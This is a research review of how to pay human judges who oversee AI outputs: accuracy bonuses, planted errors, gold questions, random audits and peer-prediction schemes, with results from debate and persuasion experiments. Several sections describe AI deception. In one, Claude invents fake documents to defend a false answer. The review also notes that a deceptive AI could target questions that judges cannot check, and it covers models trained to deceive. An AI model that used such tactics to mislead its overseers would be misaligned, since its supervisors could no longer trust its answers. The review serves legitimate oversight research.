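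*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) calculates how quickly the cost of motivating judges rises as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose catching a share *e* of the AI's errors costs a judge *e*²/2 dollars of effort per answer. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and each correct final answer earns the judge *R* dollars, checking adds an average of *Rpe* dollars to the judge's pay per answer. After subtracting the cost of effort, the judge does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*. Getting a judge to catch half of the errors therefore takes $5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

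The researchers prove that more complicated accuracy bonuses don't avoid the problem. If pay depends only on accuracy and can't fall below zero, it must grow without limit as AI errors become rarer. With planted errors, the bonus needed no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a share ρ of the answers are planted errors and catching one earns *b* dollars, the judge chooses *e* = ρ*b*. With one planted error in ten answers and a $5 bonus, the judge again catches half of the errors, and the bonus costs an average of 25 cents per answer.

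Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers, who correct some of the AI's mistakes but never reject a correct answer, so the test leaves out false alarms. When there are only two possible answers, a judge can reject everything and collect every bonus, as the third row of the table shows. The problem is smaller if judges have to supply the correct answer from many possibilities.

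Adding gold questions where the AI is right removes the advantage of rejecting everything. But if half of the gold questions are planted errors, judges earn the most by assuming, before they read an answer, that it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Suppose an answer contains an odd passage that is four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. Among the gold questions, such an answer is 80% likely to be wrong, so a judge who wants the bonus should reject it. Among ordinary answers, of which about 10% are wrong, it is only 31% likely to be wrong, so most of these rejections would be false alarms.

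Planted errors also have to look like real ones, because judges who can spot them without checking properly have no reason to check anything else. The researchers suggest altering the AI's output or reusing its genuine past mistakes, which are harder to recognise as planted. If the AI argues persuasively, an altered answer would also need an equally persuasive argument, or judges would learn to catch only the poorly argued errors.

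### Asking for a verdict before showing the advice

Judges can't earn a bonus by copying the AI if they must answer before seeing its answer and the bonus depends on that first answer. In the photo experiment, the AI's label appeared before people chose whether to solve the photo, so they could press "solve" and repeat the label.

Giving a verdict first doesn't necessarily make judges more sceptical. In the freelancers' experiment, judges stated their confidence in each answer before seeing what GPT-4 had chosen. They still became more confident in its wrong answers after reading them, and more confident again after researching them online. Even those who could earn $15 for each correct answer did so. Some said they accepted an answer because their research found nothing to contradict it. Everyone gave a first estimate, so the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred even more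 without one.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and stick to a wrong answer they have committed to. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people were right only 55% of the time before they talked to the chatbot. A judge with that accuracy who never changed their mind would reject about 45% of the AI's correct answers. Paying for the first verdict could make this worse if it encourages judges to defend their original choice.

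This approach works best when judges can do the task themselves, as they often could with the photos. When they judge a debate about a story they haven't read, their first verdict is close to a random guess, so a bonus for getting it right would mostly reward luck.

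## Do judges with money at stake still fall for persuasive wrong arguments?

Judges who can earn more by being right still often accept persuasive falsehoods. In one online quiz, the most accurate players won £10, yet an AI arguing for the wrong answers cut accuracy from 70% to 55%. The researchers didn't vary the prize, so the players might have done even worse without it.

### A quiz with an unreliable partner

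Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States. They made 354 of them persuaders and gave the other 888 a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. (The first author is Jiacheng Liu. Gefei Liu is the first author of the detective-story experiment.)

Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 discussed each question with a human persuader and 354 discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not be helpful.

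Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as Port Vila and "Port Alba" for the capital of Vanuatu. A third set asked for forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher two weeks later.

A second study paid 559 people on the same terms but used a different AI model, DeepSeek v3. It replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

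| Persuader | Accuracy working alone | Accuracy with honest advice | Accuracy with deceptive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers were less accurate than people working alone, by 15 percentage points with Claude and 8 points with human persuaders. Claude therefore seems to have talked people out of roughly one in five of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Quiz takers went along with Claude 45.7% of the time and with human persuaders 35.4%, but these figures overstate the effect of persuasion because people working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong anyway.

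Honest advice helped almost as much as deceptive advice hurt, so average accuracy across both was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, about the same as for people working alone. But talking to Claude raised average confidence by about 12 points, from 66.5% alone to 78.9%. Average confidence with a human was 75.3%.

DeepSeek's results are harder to compare with those of the human persuaders, who took part only in the first study. On the question types used in both studies, people followed DeepSeek's deceptive advice 34.7% of the time and the humans' 28.2%. The rates for honest advice did not differ significantly.

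The AI models wrote more than the human persuaders did, with Claude averaging 70 words per question and the humans 14. The models also hedged less and used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". People who read more of these words followed the advice more often, which may explain part of Claude's advantage. The researchers didn't vary the wording separately, so these words may only be a sign of something else that made Claude convincing.

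Both models are old. The version of Claude dates from October 2024, and the first study ran in February 2025. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues cite evidence that each generation of models has been more persuasive than the last, so a current model might mislead paid quiz takers more often.

### What the prize was worth

Every participant received £5 for about half an hour. The most accurate quiz takers also won £10 each, a form of tournament pay, with 50 prizes for the 708 who had a persuader and 25 for the 180 who worked alone. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders also won £10 each.

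A quiz taker with a persuader therefore had about a 7% chance of winning, worth 71 pence on average. A human persuader had a 14% chance, worth £1.41, so human persuaders had on average twice as much to gain from persuading as quiz takers had from answering correctly.

As in other tournaments, the least accurate people had the least to gain from improving. If winning took ten right answers out of ten, improving from 70% to 80% accuracy was worth 79 pence, but improving from 55% to 65% was worth only 11 pence. Luck also mattered, since some people got more deceptive advice than others.

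People working alone had twice the chance of a prize, so pay could explain some of the difference between them and the other quiz takers. But it can't explain why Claude was more persuasive than the humans, because both of those groups of quiz takers competed for the same 50 prizes.

Even a highly motivated quiz taker could do little to check the advice. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues banned web searches and other AI tools, and people with a persuader had to spend between two and three minutes on each question. They could only think harder or ask the persuader another question. A larger prize might have more effect on judges who can do their own research.

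### Catching the AI in a lie

Quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, but its advantage shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from deceptive advice, which quiz takers followed 1.6 points less often with each question. If that trend was steady, people followed about 53% of Claude's deceptive advice on the first question and 39% on the last. DeepSeek's persuasiveness fell similarly, but the human persuaders' did not.

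People may have learned to distrust the AI when it argued against something they knew. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues looked at cases where someone remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments. Overall compliance was 72.6% before such a case and 60.5% after it. There was no such drop with human persuaders. The comparison doesn't establish that these cases caused the drop, because people who catch a lie may know more or be more sceptical to begin with.

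Judges can learn this way only from questions they can already answer. Most people know that Neil Armstrong landed on the moon and "Lassie Armstrong" did not. A judge supervising an AI on an unfamiliar subject may never catch it in such an obvious lie. A deceptive AI could also save its false claims for questions it expects the judge can't answer.

### Fifty cents for naming the culprit

The October 2026 detective-story experiment by Gefei Liu and colleagues tested persuasive style within a debate. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, and the 369 judges saw the debate but not the story. Judges received a $4.50 fee, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict.

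In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique meant to exploit a common bias. That side might pad out its case, use technical jargon, rely on faulty logic, or keep returning to facts from its opening statement. It accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and none away from it, so the experiment tested techniques that had already worked on an AI.

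The techniques moved human verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Each estimate was based on only about 75 verdicts, too few to tell whether one technique worked better than another.

The 8.6 figure is an average that hides an odd pattern:

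| Who used the technique | Share of verdicts for the first speaker |
|---|---|
| First speaker | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 49.7% |
| Neither | 70.8% |

The published estimate is half the difference between the first two rows. The technique helped the second speaker a great deal compared with ordinary debates but didn't help the first speaker at all. There were only 72 verdicts on ordinary debates, so the last figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. It is still possible that rhetoric helps mainly the side that is otherwise losing.

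Only just over half of the judges' verdicts were right, both overall and in the debates without manipulation. On average, judges earned about 26 cents of the 50-cent bonus, barely more than they would have by flipping a coin.

Some of this was because some stories were difficult. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. In the story about a stolen necklace, judges who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in the carpet, were right 85% of the time. The others were right only 25% of the time, and many had focused on a colonel whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace.

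Gefei Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and the truthful side went first in the two easiest stories. With only four stories, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the order.

### Confidence and spotting the trick

Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater, though this result was barely statistically significant.

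Noticing the manipulation didn't make judges more accurate either. Of those who saw a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who saw an ordinary one. Only 30% could say which side had used the technique. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time.

This could mean that spotting a trick helps people resist it, but judges answered these questions after giving their verdicts, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who reported a trick were also no more accurate, at 52% compared with 51% for everyone else. Honest debaters can use jargon too, so judges who penalize it can end up rejecting the truth.

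In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, confident judges were much more reliable. Those who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 94% of the time. The judges had weeks of practice, and the interface marked which quotations came from the story.

The researchers had also tried to teach good calibration with a quadratic score, a proper scoring rule. Judges found it confusing, and many thought the best strategy was always to claim the highest possible confidence. The researchers dropped the score, told judges to aim for calibrated answers and had them play a calibration training game instead.

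### Wrong advisers and judges without a known bonus

Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour and don't mention a bonus for correct verdicts. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong about 40% of the time. Most of the difference between debate and consultancy came from consultancies where the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

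In tests with AI judges, making debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, because it helped the honest side more, but making consultants, who argue unopposed, more persuasive lowered it. A judge who hears only one side may therefore become easier to mislead as models improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* looks more closely at how one consultant who is wrong can affect judges. The judges gave a verdict on a claim about COVID-19, questioned the consultant over three rounds and then gave a final verdict. It is unclear whether they could earn anything extra for accuracy.

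| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Share of final verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when the consultant argued against it. Across all sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. When the consultant argued for the right answer, accuracy rose from 62% to 84%.

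People with mainstream scientific views were more easily misled than people sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that hearing both sides protected the mainstream group. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard only one side.

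### "Not enough" does not mean "no effect"

These experiments show that judges paid for accuracy can still be persuaded by wrong arguments. They can't show how much the payment helped, because they didn't compare judges who faced the same arguments for different rewards. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues offered the same prizes to everyone who had a persuader. Gefei Liu and colleagues planned a $1 bonus but cut it to 50 cents to save money, and they offered every judge the smaller sum.

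The published results can't show whether the prize helped judges resist Claude's deceptive advice. If the advice would have cut accuracy to 45% without a prize, instead of 55%, then the prize prevented 10 points of a 25-point drop, which would be a valuable effect. But the results would look the same if accuracy would have been 55% with or without the prize.

Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of a bonus. Khan's judges had no known bonus and made far fewer mistakes than the quiz takers who could win £10, but they were also trained, carefully selected and better paid, and they could see genuine quotations.

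The experiments that did vary pay are more informative. In them, bonuses clearly reduced overreliance only when people could easily check the AI's route through a maze. But most of these experiments gave people a wrong answer, with or without an explanation, rather than an adviser who tried to persuade them in conversation. A bonus could work better or worse against such an adviser.

### Why money may not change a verdict

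As the effort model implies, a judge who already believes a falsehood will accept it however large the bonus is. A larger bonus can change the verdict only if it leads the judge to do something that might change their mind, such as rereading the arguments or asking another question.

That extra effort may not help if the only source a judge can question is the one lying. In the quiz, one false statement was that "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude defended it by claiming that early monastery documents listed him as Luther Martin. When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude invented a registry in Erfurt and some early letters signed "Luther".

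Reading more can make a judge less accurate. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of the right answer (odds of 7 to 3), and an adviser argues for the wrong one. The judge assumes that a true answer is twice as likely as a false one to have a plausible argument behind it, but this adviser can argue plausibly for anything.

The first argument halves the odds to 3.5 to 3. The judge is still 54% sure of the right answer and would give it. A second argument halves the odds again, to 1.75 to 3, so the judge is 37% sure of the right answer and switches to the wrong one.

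If the adviser is right half the time, a judge who always stops after one argument will be right 70% of the time. A judge who always reads two will always agree with the adviser, and so be right 50% of the time. A bonus that led the judge to read the second argument would therefore lower both accuracy and earnings. More motivation doesn't correct the judge's mistake, which is to treat a plausible argument as stronger evidence than it is.

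More discussion can also help judges spot wrong arguments. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds with an AI as the judge, accuracy rose because the consultants arguing for wrong answers became less convincing. But for human judges, being able to question the debaters led to no more accuracy than reading a finished debate.

The causes of error in Khan's study suggest roughly how much a bonus could help by making judges more attentive. The researchers read the transcripts and explanations for all 161 wrong verdicts and labelled each verdict with one or more causes.

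| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancies | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge was too trusting without plausible evidence | 14% | Not listed |
| Judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | 74% | Not applicable |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |

If a bonus had prevented every mistake involving inattention, accuracy would have risen by about 3 percentage points in debates (25% of the 12% that went wrong) and a little over 2 in consultancies. The actual gain may have been larger, because a more motivated judge might also have asked the consultant better questions, or smaller, because some of those mistakes also had causes that a bonus wouldn't have removed.

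Combining several people's verdicts helped more than that. When the researchers pooled up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. However, each judge had read a newly generated debate, so part of the gain may have come from some debates having better arguments, not from correcting careless judges.

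## How can judges be paid when nobody knows the right answer?

An accuracy bonus requires known answers, which real oversight often lacks. The three main substitutes are to mix in questions with known answers, pay an expert to check some of the verdicts afterwards, or pay judges by comparing their verdicts with one another. Only comparing judges requires no correct answers, but it can pay them for sharing a mistake.

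### Gold questions

If judges can't tell which questions are gold, a bonus on those questions gives them a reason to be careful with all of them. Suppose 10 out of 100 questions are gold. To give judges the same marginal incentive as 50 cents for every correct verdict, the overseer has to pay $5 for each correct verdict on a gold question.

Gold questions, like planted errors, fail if judges can recognise them. They may stand out because they are shorter or oddly worded, or because judges have seen them before. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using from a few tens to a hundred gold questions, since a small set is easier to exploit.

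Gold questions also have to be as hard as the rest. Suppose careful reading raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% on ordinary questions, but only from 95% to 97% on easy gold ones. With ten gold questions paying $5 per correct answer, careful reading earns the judge an extra $1 on average. If the gold questions were as hard as the others, it would earn an extra $10.

This is difficult to arrange, because gold questions also need answers beyond dispute. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model, an AI trained to predict which response people prefer, to find the pairs of chatbot responses with the clearest answers. Judges are probably also hardest to mislead on those pairs. Questions that experts have settled but judges still find hard would be better gold questions for oversight.

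The researchers tested gold questions on 90 people, who each chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The gold questions looked like the others for 45 people, while the remaining 45 saw gold questions that contained an instruction to pick a particular response.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold answers right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one gold answer wrong |
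|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the instructions. With so few people, the standard error on the difference between those gaps is at least about 5 points, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more accurate, because everyone could earn it.

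### How many answers does somebody have to check?

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with Shang Liu as first author, examines how many checks a company needs. In its model, a worker chooses how carefully to label data, and the company sees only *n* checked labels. The company wants the worker to choose the level of care it would pay for if it could observe care directly. Relying on checks leaves the company worse off than observing care directly would, but this shortfall shrinks as *n* grows.

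With a threshold bonus, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(*n* log *n*). With pay that rises steadily with the number of labels that pass the check, it is proportional to 1/*n*, and the researchers prove that no payment rule makes it shrink faster. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to 44% of its original size with a threshold bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

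Threshold bonuses improve more slowly because extra checks make a worker's score more predictable. Someone comfortably above the threshold can then take less care and still be fairly sure of passing. These rates describe what happens as *n* grows, so they don't show which scheme is better with five gold questions. They also depend on the assumption that workers dislike risk. If workers care only about average pay and the company can set payments as high or as low as it likes, even one check can be enough.

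Identifying careless workers takes more checks than motivating them. On three of the four datasets Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per worker, because many of the choices were close. They point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

Verdicts with definite answers are easier to check. By a rough calculation, 25 gold questions are enough to tell a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is guessing, with about a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. Telling 80% accuracy from 70% takes about 200 questions. Most oversight studies collect far fewer than 200 verdicts from each judge.

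Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, asking the same question twice to see whether the worker gives the same answer. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and it works well in their model because careless workers choose at random. It would be a poor check on overreliance, because a judge who accepts everything the AI says is perfectly consistent.

### Random audits

Suppose an expert can settle any of the questions, but only at a cost. Once the verdicts are in, the overseer picks a share *q* of them at random for the expert to check, and pays *b*/*q* for each checked verdict that is correct. A verdict with probability *p* of being right earns, on average,

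*q* × *p* × *b*/*q* = *pb*.

If an expert checks a random share *p* of verdicts and the overseer pays *b*/*p* for each checked verdict that is correct, the judge's expected pay is the same as if every verdict were checked and each correct one paid *b*. The gain in expected pay from being more accurate is also the same. To match a 50-cent bonus while checking 5% of verdicts, for example, the overseer pays $10 for each checked verdict that is correct. Judges can't prepare for the checked questions, as they can with recognisable gold questions, because the checked questions are chosen only after the judges have answered.

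The same method works for stated confidence. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that proper scoring rules still favour honesty when there is only some chance of a check. For example, researchers could pay people for predicting whether ten studies will replicate, even if only one might be repeated.

Audits save a lot of expert time. If a check costs $50, checking all 1,000 verdicts costs $50,000, and checking 5% of them costs $2,500. The total paid in bonuses is the same on average in both cases.

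Random checks make the judge's pay riskier, however. Someone who gives 20 verdicts with 80% accuracy expects $8 in bonuses either way, but the standard deviation is 89 cents if the expert checks every verdict and $8.76 if each verdict has a separate 5% chance of being checked. In the second case, the judge has a 44% chance of earning no bonus.

Checking exactly one of the 20 verdicts reduces this risk. The judge then has an 80% chance of winning $10 and otherwise gets nothing. Greater accuracy always improves the chance of winning, so even a judge who dislikes risk has a reason to be careful, though they may value the gamble at less than $8.

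The choice of which verdicts to check must not depend on what the judge said. If experts checked only rejections, accepting an answer would never earn anything. Judges also have to believe that the checks will happen. The experts must be harder to fool than the judges, or judges will be paid for making the same mistakes as the experts.

### Paying judges who agree

The simplest peer comparison is agreement pay, which pays a judge for matching another judge chosen at random. It became well known through an online game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored when their labels matched. Lehmann illustrates the drawback with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

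The same thing can happen with verdicts. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a careful judge accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. Careful judges then reject 22% of all answers. A judge who finds what looks like an error should put the chance that the answer is wrong at 64%. But the chance that another careful judge also rejects it is only 48%, so agreement pay gives the judge a small incentive to accept an answer that is probably wrong.

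Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the peer prediction method as a remedy in 2005. It treats each verdict as a forecast of what another judge will say, and pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In this example, a rejection counts as a forecast of a 48% chance that another judge will reject, and an acceptance as a forecast of a 15% chance. The judge who found an error expects a 48% chance, so rejecting the answer pays best.

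*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes honest reporting under this method as an equilibrium, meaning a judge does best by being honest if everyone else is. But there are other equilibria, such as one where judges agree to accept every answer, which can earn them more than honest judges without reading anything. The overseer also has to know the probabilities in the example, and in real oversight nobody knows how often the AI is right.

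Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested in 2013 that judges answer several questions and earn money only for agreeing with each other more often than they would by chance. In a simple version, the overseer pays a judge for matching another judge's verdict on the same question and subtracts the chance that their verdicts on different questions would match. Judges who accept everything match just as often on different questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

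The table compares these payments, with a stake of one dollar per verdict.

| Payment rule | Judge who found an error rejects the answer | Same judge accepts it | Average if everyone is careful and honest | Everyone accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement pay | 48 cents | 52 cents | 77 cents | $1.00 |
| Peer prediction | 75 cents | 64 cents | 85 cents | 98 cents |
| Agreement beyond chance | 26 cents | −26 cents | 12 cents | 0 |

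### When one argument misleads most of the judges

Suppose an AI defends a wrong answer so well that 70% of judges accept it. Under agreement pay, where a judge earns 50 cents for matching another judge, those who accept the answer have a 70% chance of a match and earn 35 cents on average. Those who reject it have a 30% chance and earn 15 cents. A 50-cent accuracy bonus would pay only the judges who rejected the answer.

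A judge who takes the time to find the flaw therefore earns less for finding it. If judges see their earnings after each question, they may learn to go along with whatever sounds convincing.

Paying for agreement beyond chance can reverse this. In the example above, judges normally reject 22% of answers. On this question they reject 30%, so a rejection is more likely than usual to match another judge's. Those who rejected the answer gain 8 cents per dollar staked, and those who accepted it lose 8 cents. But if the argument fools 85% of judges, only 15% reject the answer, which is below the usual rate, and the misled judges gain instead. The correction fails when the AI's false answers are as convincing as its true ones.

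*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar correction on people who shared a bias. Under its rule, the peer truth serum, matching another worker's answer pays more when that answer has been rare on other tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photo of a crowd that contained 34 of them. The average error was about 1 without a hint, and 5.6 when the researchers told workers that such pictures contained 60 devices on average.

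Adding more workers would not have fixed this bias, because they were all wrong in the same direction. Faltings and colleagues report that their bonus corrected it and increased accuracy by as much as 80%. The result is encouraging, but these workers could recount the devices, whereas a judge in a debate may have no independent way to check the argument.

### Does the truth serum escape the problem?

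The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each judge for a verdict and for a prediction of how many other judges will give each verdict. It gives high scores to verdicts that are more common than the judges predicted, even if most people disagree with them. The main part of a judge's score is

log₂(actual share giving this verdict / predicted share).

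The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Whether this helps the judges who weren't misled depends on what everyone predicts. In both cases below, 70% of judges accept the false answer.

| | The others know that most people will be fooled | The others think the error is obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Misled judges predict that this share will accept | 90% | 70% |
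| The other judges predict that this share will accept | 80% | 20% |
| Main score for accepting | −0.31 | +0.54 |
| Main score for rejecting | +1.29 | −0.42 |

Judges who see the flaw score well if they also realise that the argument is persuasive, because rejections are then more common than the group predicted. If they assume that everyone else will see the flaw too, rejections are less common than predicted, and the misled judges score better. Under the truth serum, judges therefore need to understand other people's mistakes as well as the question itself.

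Prelec showed that honest answers give the highest expected score, even for people who think they are in the minority. The result requires that the group is large, that the other judges are also honest, and that all judges start with the same beliefs about how people will answer. Lehmann notes that these beliefs often differ a lot. Later versions of the scheme work with as few as two or three judges.

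Even if all these conditions hold, the truth serum rewards honesty, so a judge who sincerely believes a falsehood does best by reporting it.

### Agreeing without a conspiracy

Judges can coordinate without talking to each other. Suppose they all accept answers longer than 200 words and reject shorter ones, and half the answers are long. Their verdicts always match on the same question and match half the time on different questions. Paying for agreement beyond chance gives them 50 cents per dollar of stake, while careful and honest judges earn 12 cents. Judges could coordinate on an AI's confident tone in the same way.

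*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this problem is general. When judges share a cue they can observe with little effort, no scheme that uses only their reports can guarantee that honest work pays best, unless the overseer already knows how honest reports should be distributed.

They then ask whether peer comparison can at least reduce the number of expert checks. They compare two schemes in which experts check only some verdicts. One pays for the rest by peer comparison, and the other pays a flat amount for them. They prove that, for a wide range of peer schemes, paying the flat amount requires no more checks than peer comparison, and often fewer.

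For example, suppose careful reading costs a judge 20 cents of effort and raises the chance of matching the expert from 50% to 80%. If a match pays $5, careful reading raises the judge's expected pay by $1.50 when the expert checks the verdict. If everything else earns flat pay, the judge should read carefully whenever the chance of a check is above 13%. With peer comparison, a judge who stops following the shared cue also loses the money from matching the other judges, so the checks have to make up for that loss.

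The proof assumes a fixed reward for matching the expert, but an overseer who can raise that reward can check fewer verdicts, as in the audit formula. Gao and colleagues report that combining occasional checks with flat rewards worked well over three years in a large class where students graded each other's work.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Lehmann describes the first experiment on peer prediction, in which Mechanical Turk workers played a simple reporting game many times and saw exactly what each combination of reports would pay. They soon settled on dishonest reports that earned more, while workers on flat pay were more honest. The game made collusion unusually easy, and honest reports took no effort, so flat pay had an advantage it might not have in a harder task.

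Paying people for matching each other's answers works better when they have real work to do and little chance to coordinate. Faltings and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words. Paying them for matching a random worker's answer raised accuracy more than paying them for matching the known answer.

A promising variation pays people for predicting what a more skilled group will say. Lehmann reports that Karger and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 1,284 people in 2021. Some received flat pay, some were paid for being close to the real outcome, and some were paid for being close to the forecasts of people with excellent records. Those paid for predicting the skilled forecasters were more accurate than those on flat pay. They were not significantly less accurate than those paid by the real outcome, and spent as long on the questions. An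 overseer could use the same method by having experts judge a few of the cases, but judges would then be paid for sharing any error the experts made.

Evidence for the Bayesian truth serum is harder to interpret, because most experiments told people that honest answers would earn the most without explaining the scoring. In one study, people who didn't have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings. With this message the figure was 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the money was real.

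Lehmann argues that such results show the effect of the message, since people can't respond to a formula they haven't seen. The message may also be untrue, because honesty earns the most only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. After reviewing more than 25 schemes, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet.

Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual proofs, like the case for the quadratic rule, assume that judges care only about their average score. This may not be true if judges dislike risk or if the score counts towards a threshold bonus. The paper proposes a scheme for two-answer questions that makes honesty the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

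### Using language models to compare written answers

Most of these schemes compare answers chosen from a short list, but written rationales rarely match exactly because two judges can give the same reason in different words. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely one person's text is, given another's. An overseer could then pay a judge whose rationale helps predict what other judges wrote. The theory assumes that the model's estimates are accurate, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

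*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the idea to score AI answers directly. A small language model estimates the probability of one AI's answer before and after reading a second AI's answer. If the probability rises from 10% to 20%, the second AI's answer earns log₂(0.2/0.1) = 1 point.

They used these scores to retrain a model that they had first trained to deceive. The scoring model had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it scored, yet the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. The peer scores worked better than judgments from a model with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still separated honest answers from deceptive ones when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

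These results come from AI models, so they don't show how people would respond to being paid this way. In the retraining experiment, only one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive. Honest answers could help predict each other because most answers were honest. If 70% of human judges accepted the same false argument, their rationales would probably repeat it, and each would help predict the others. The same would happen if the judges all asked one chatbot to write their reasons.
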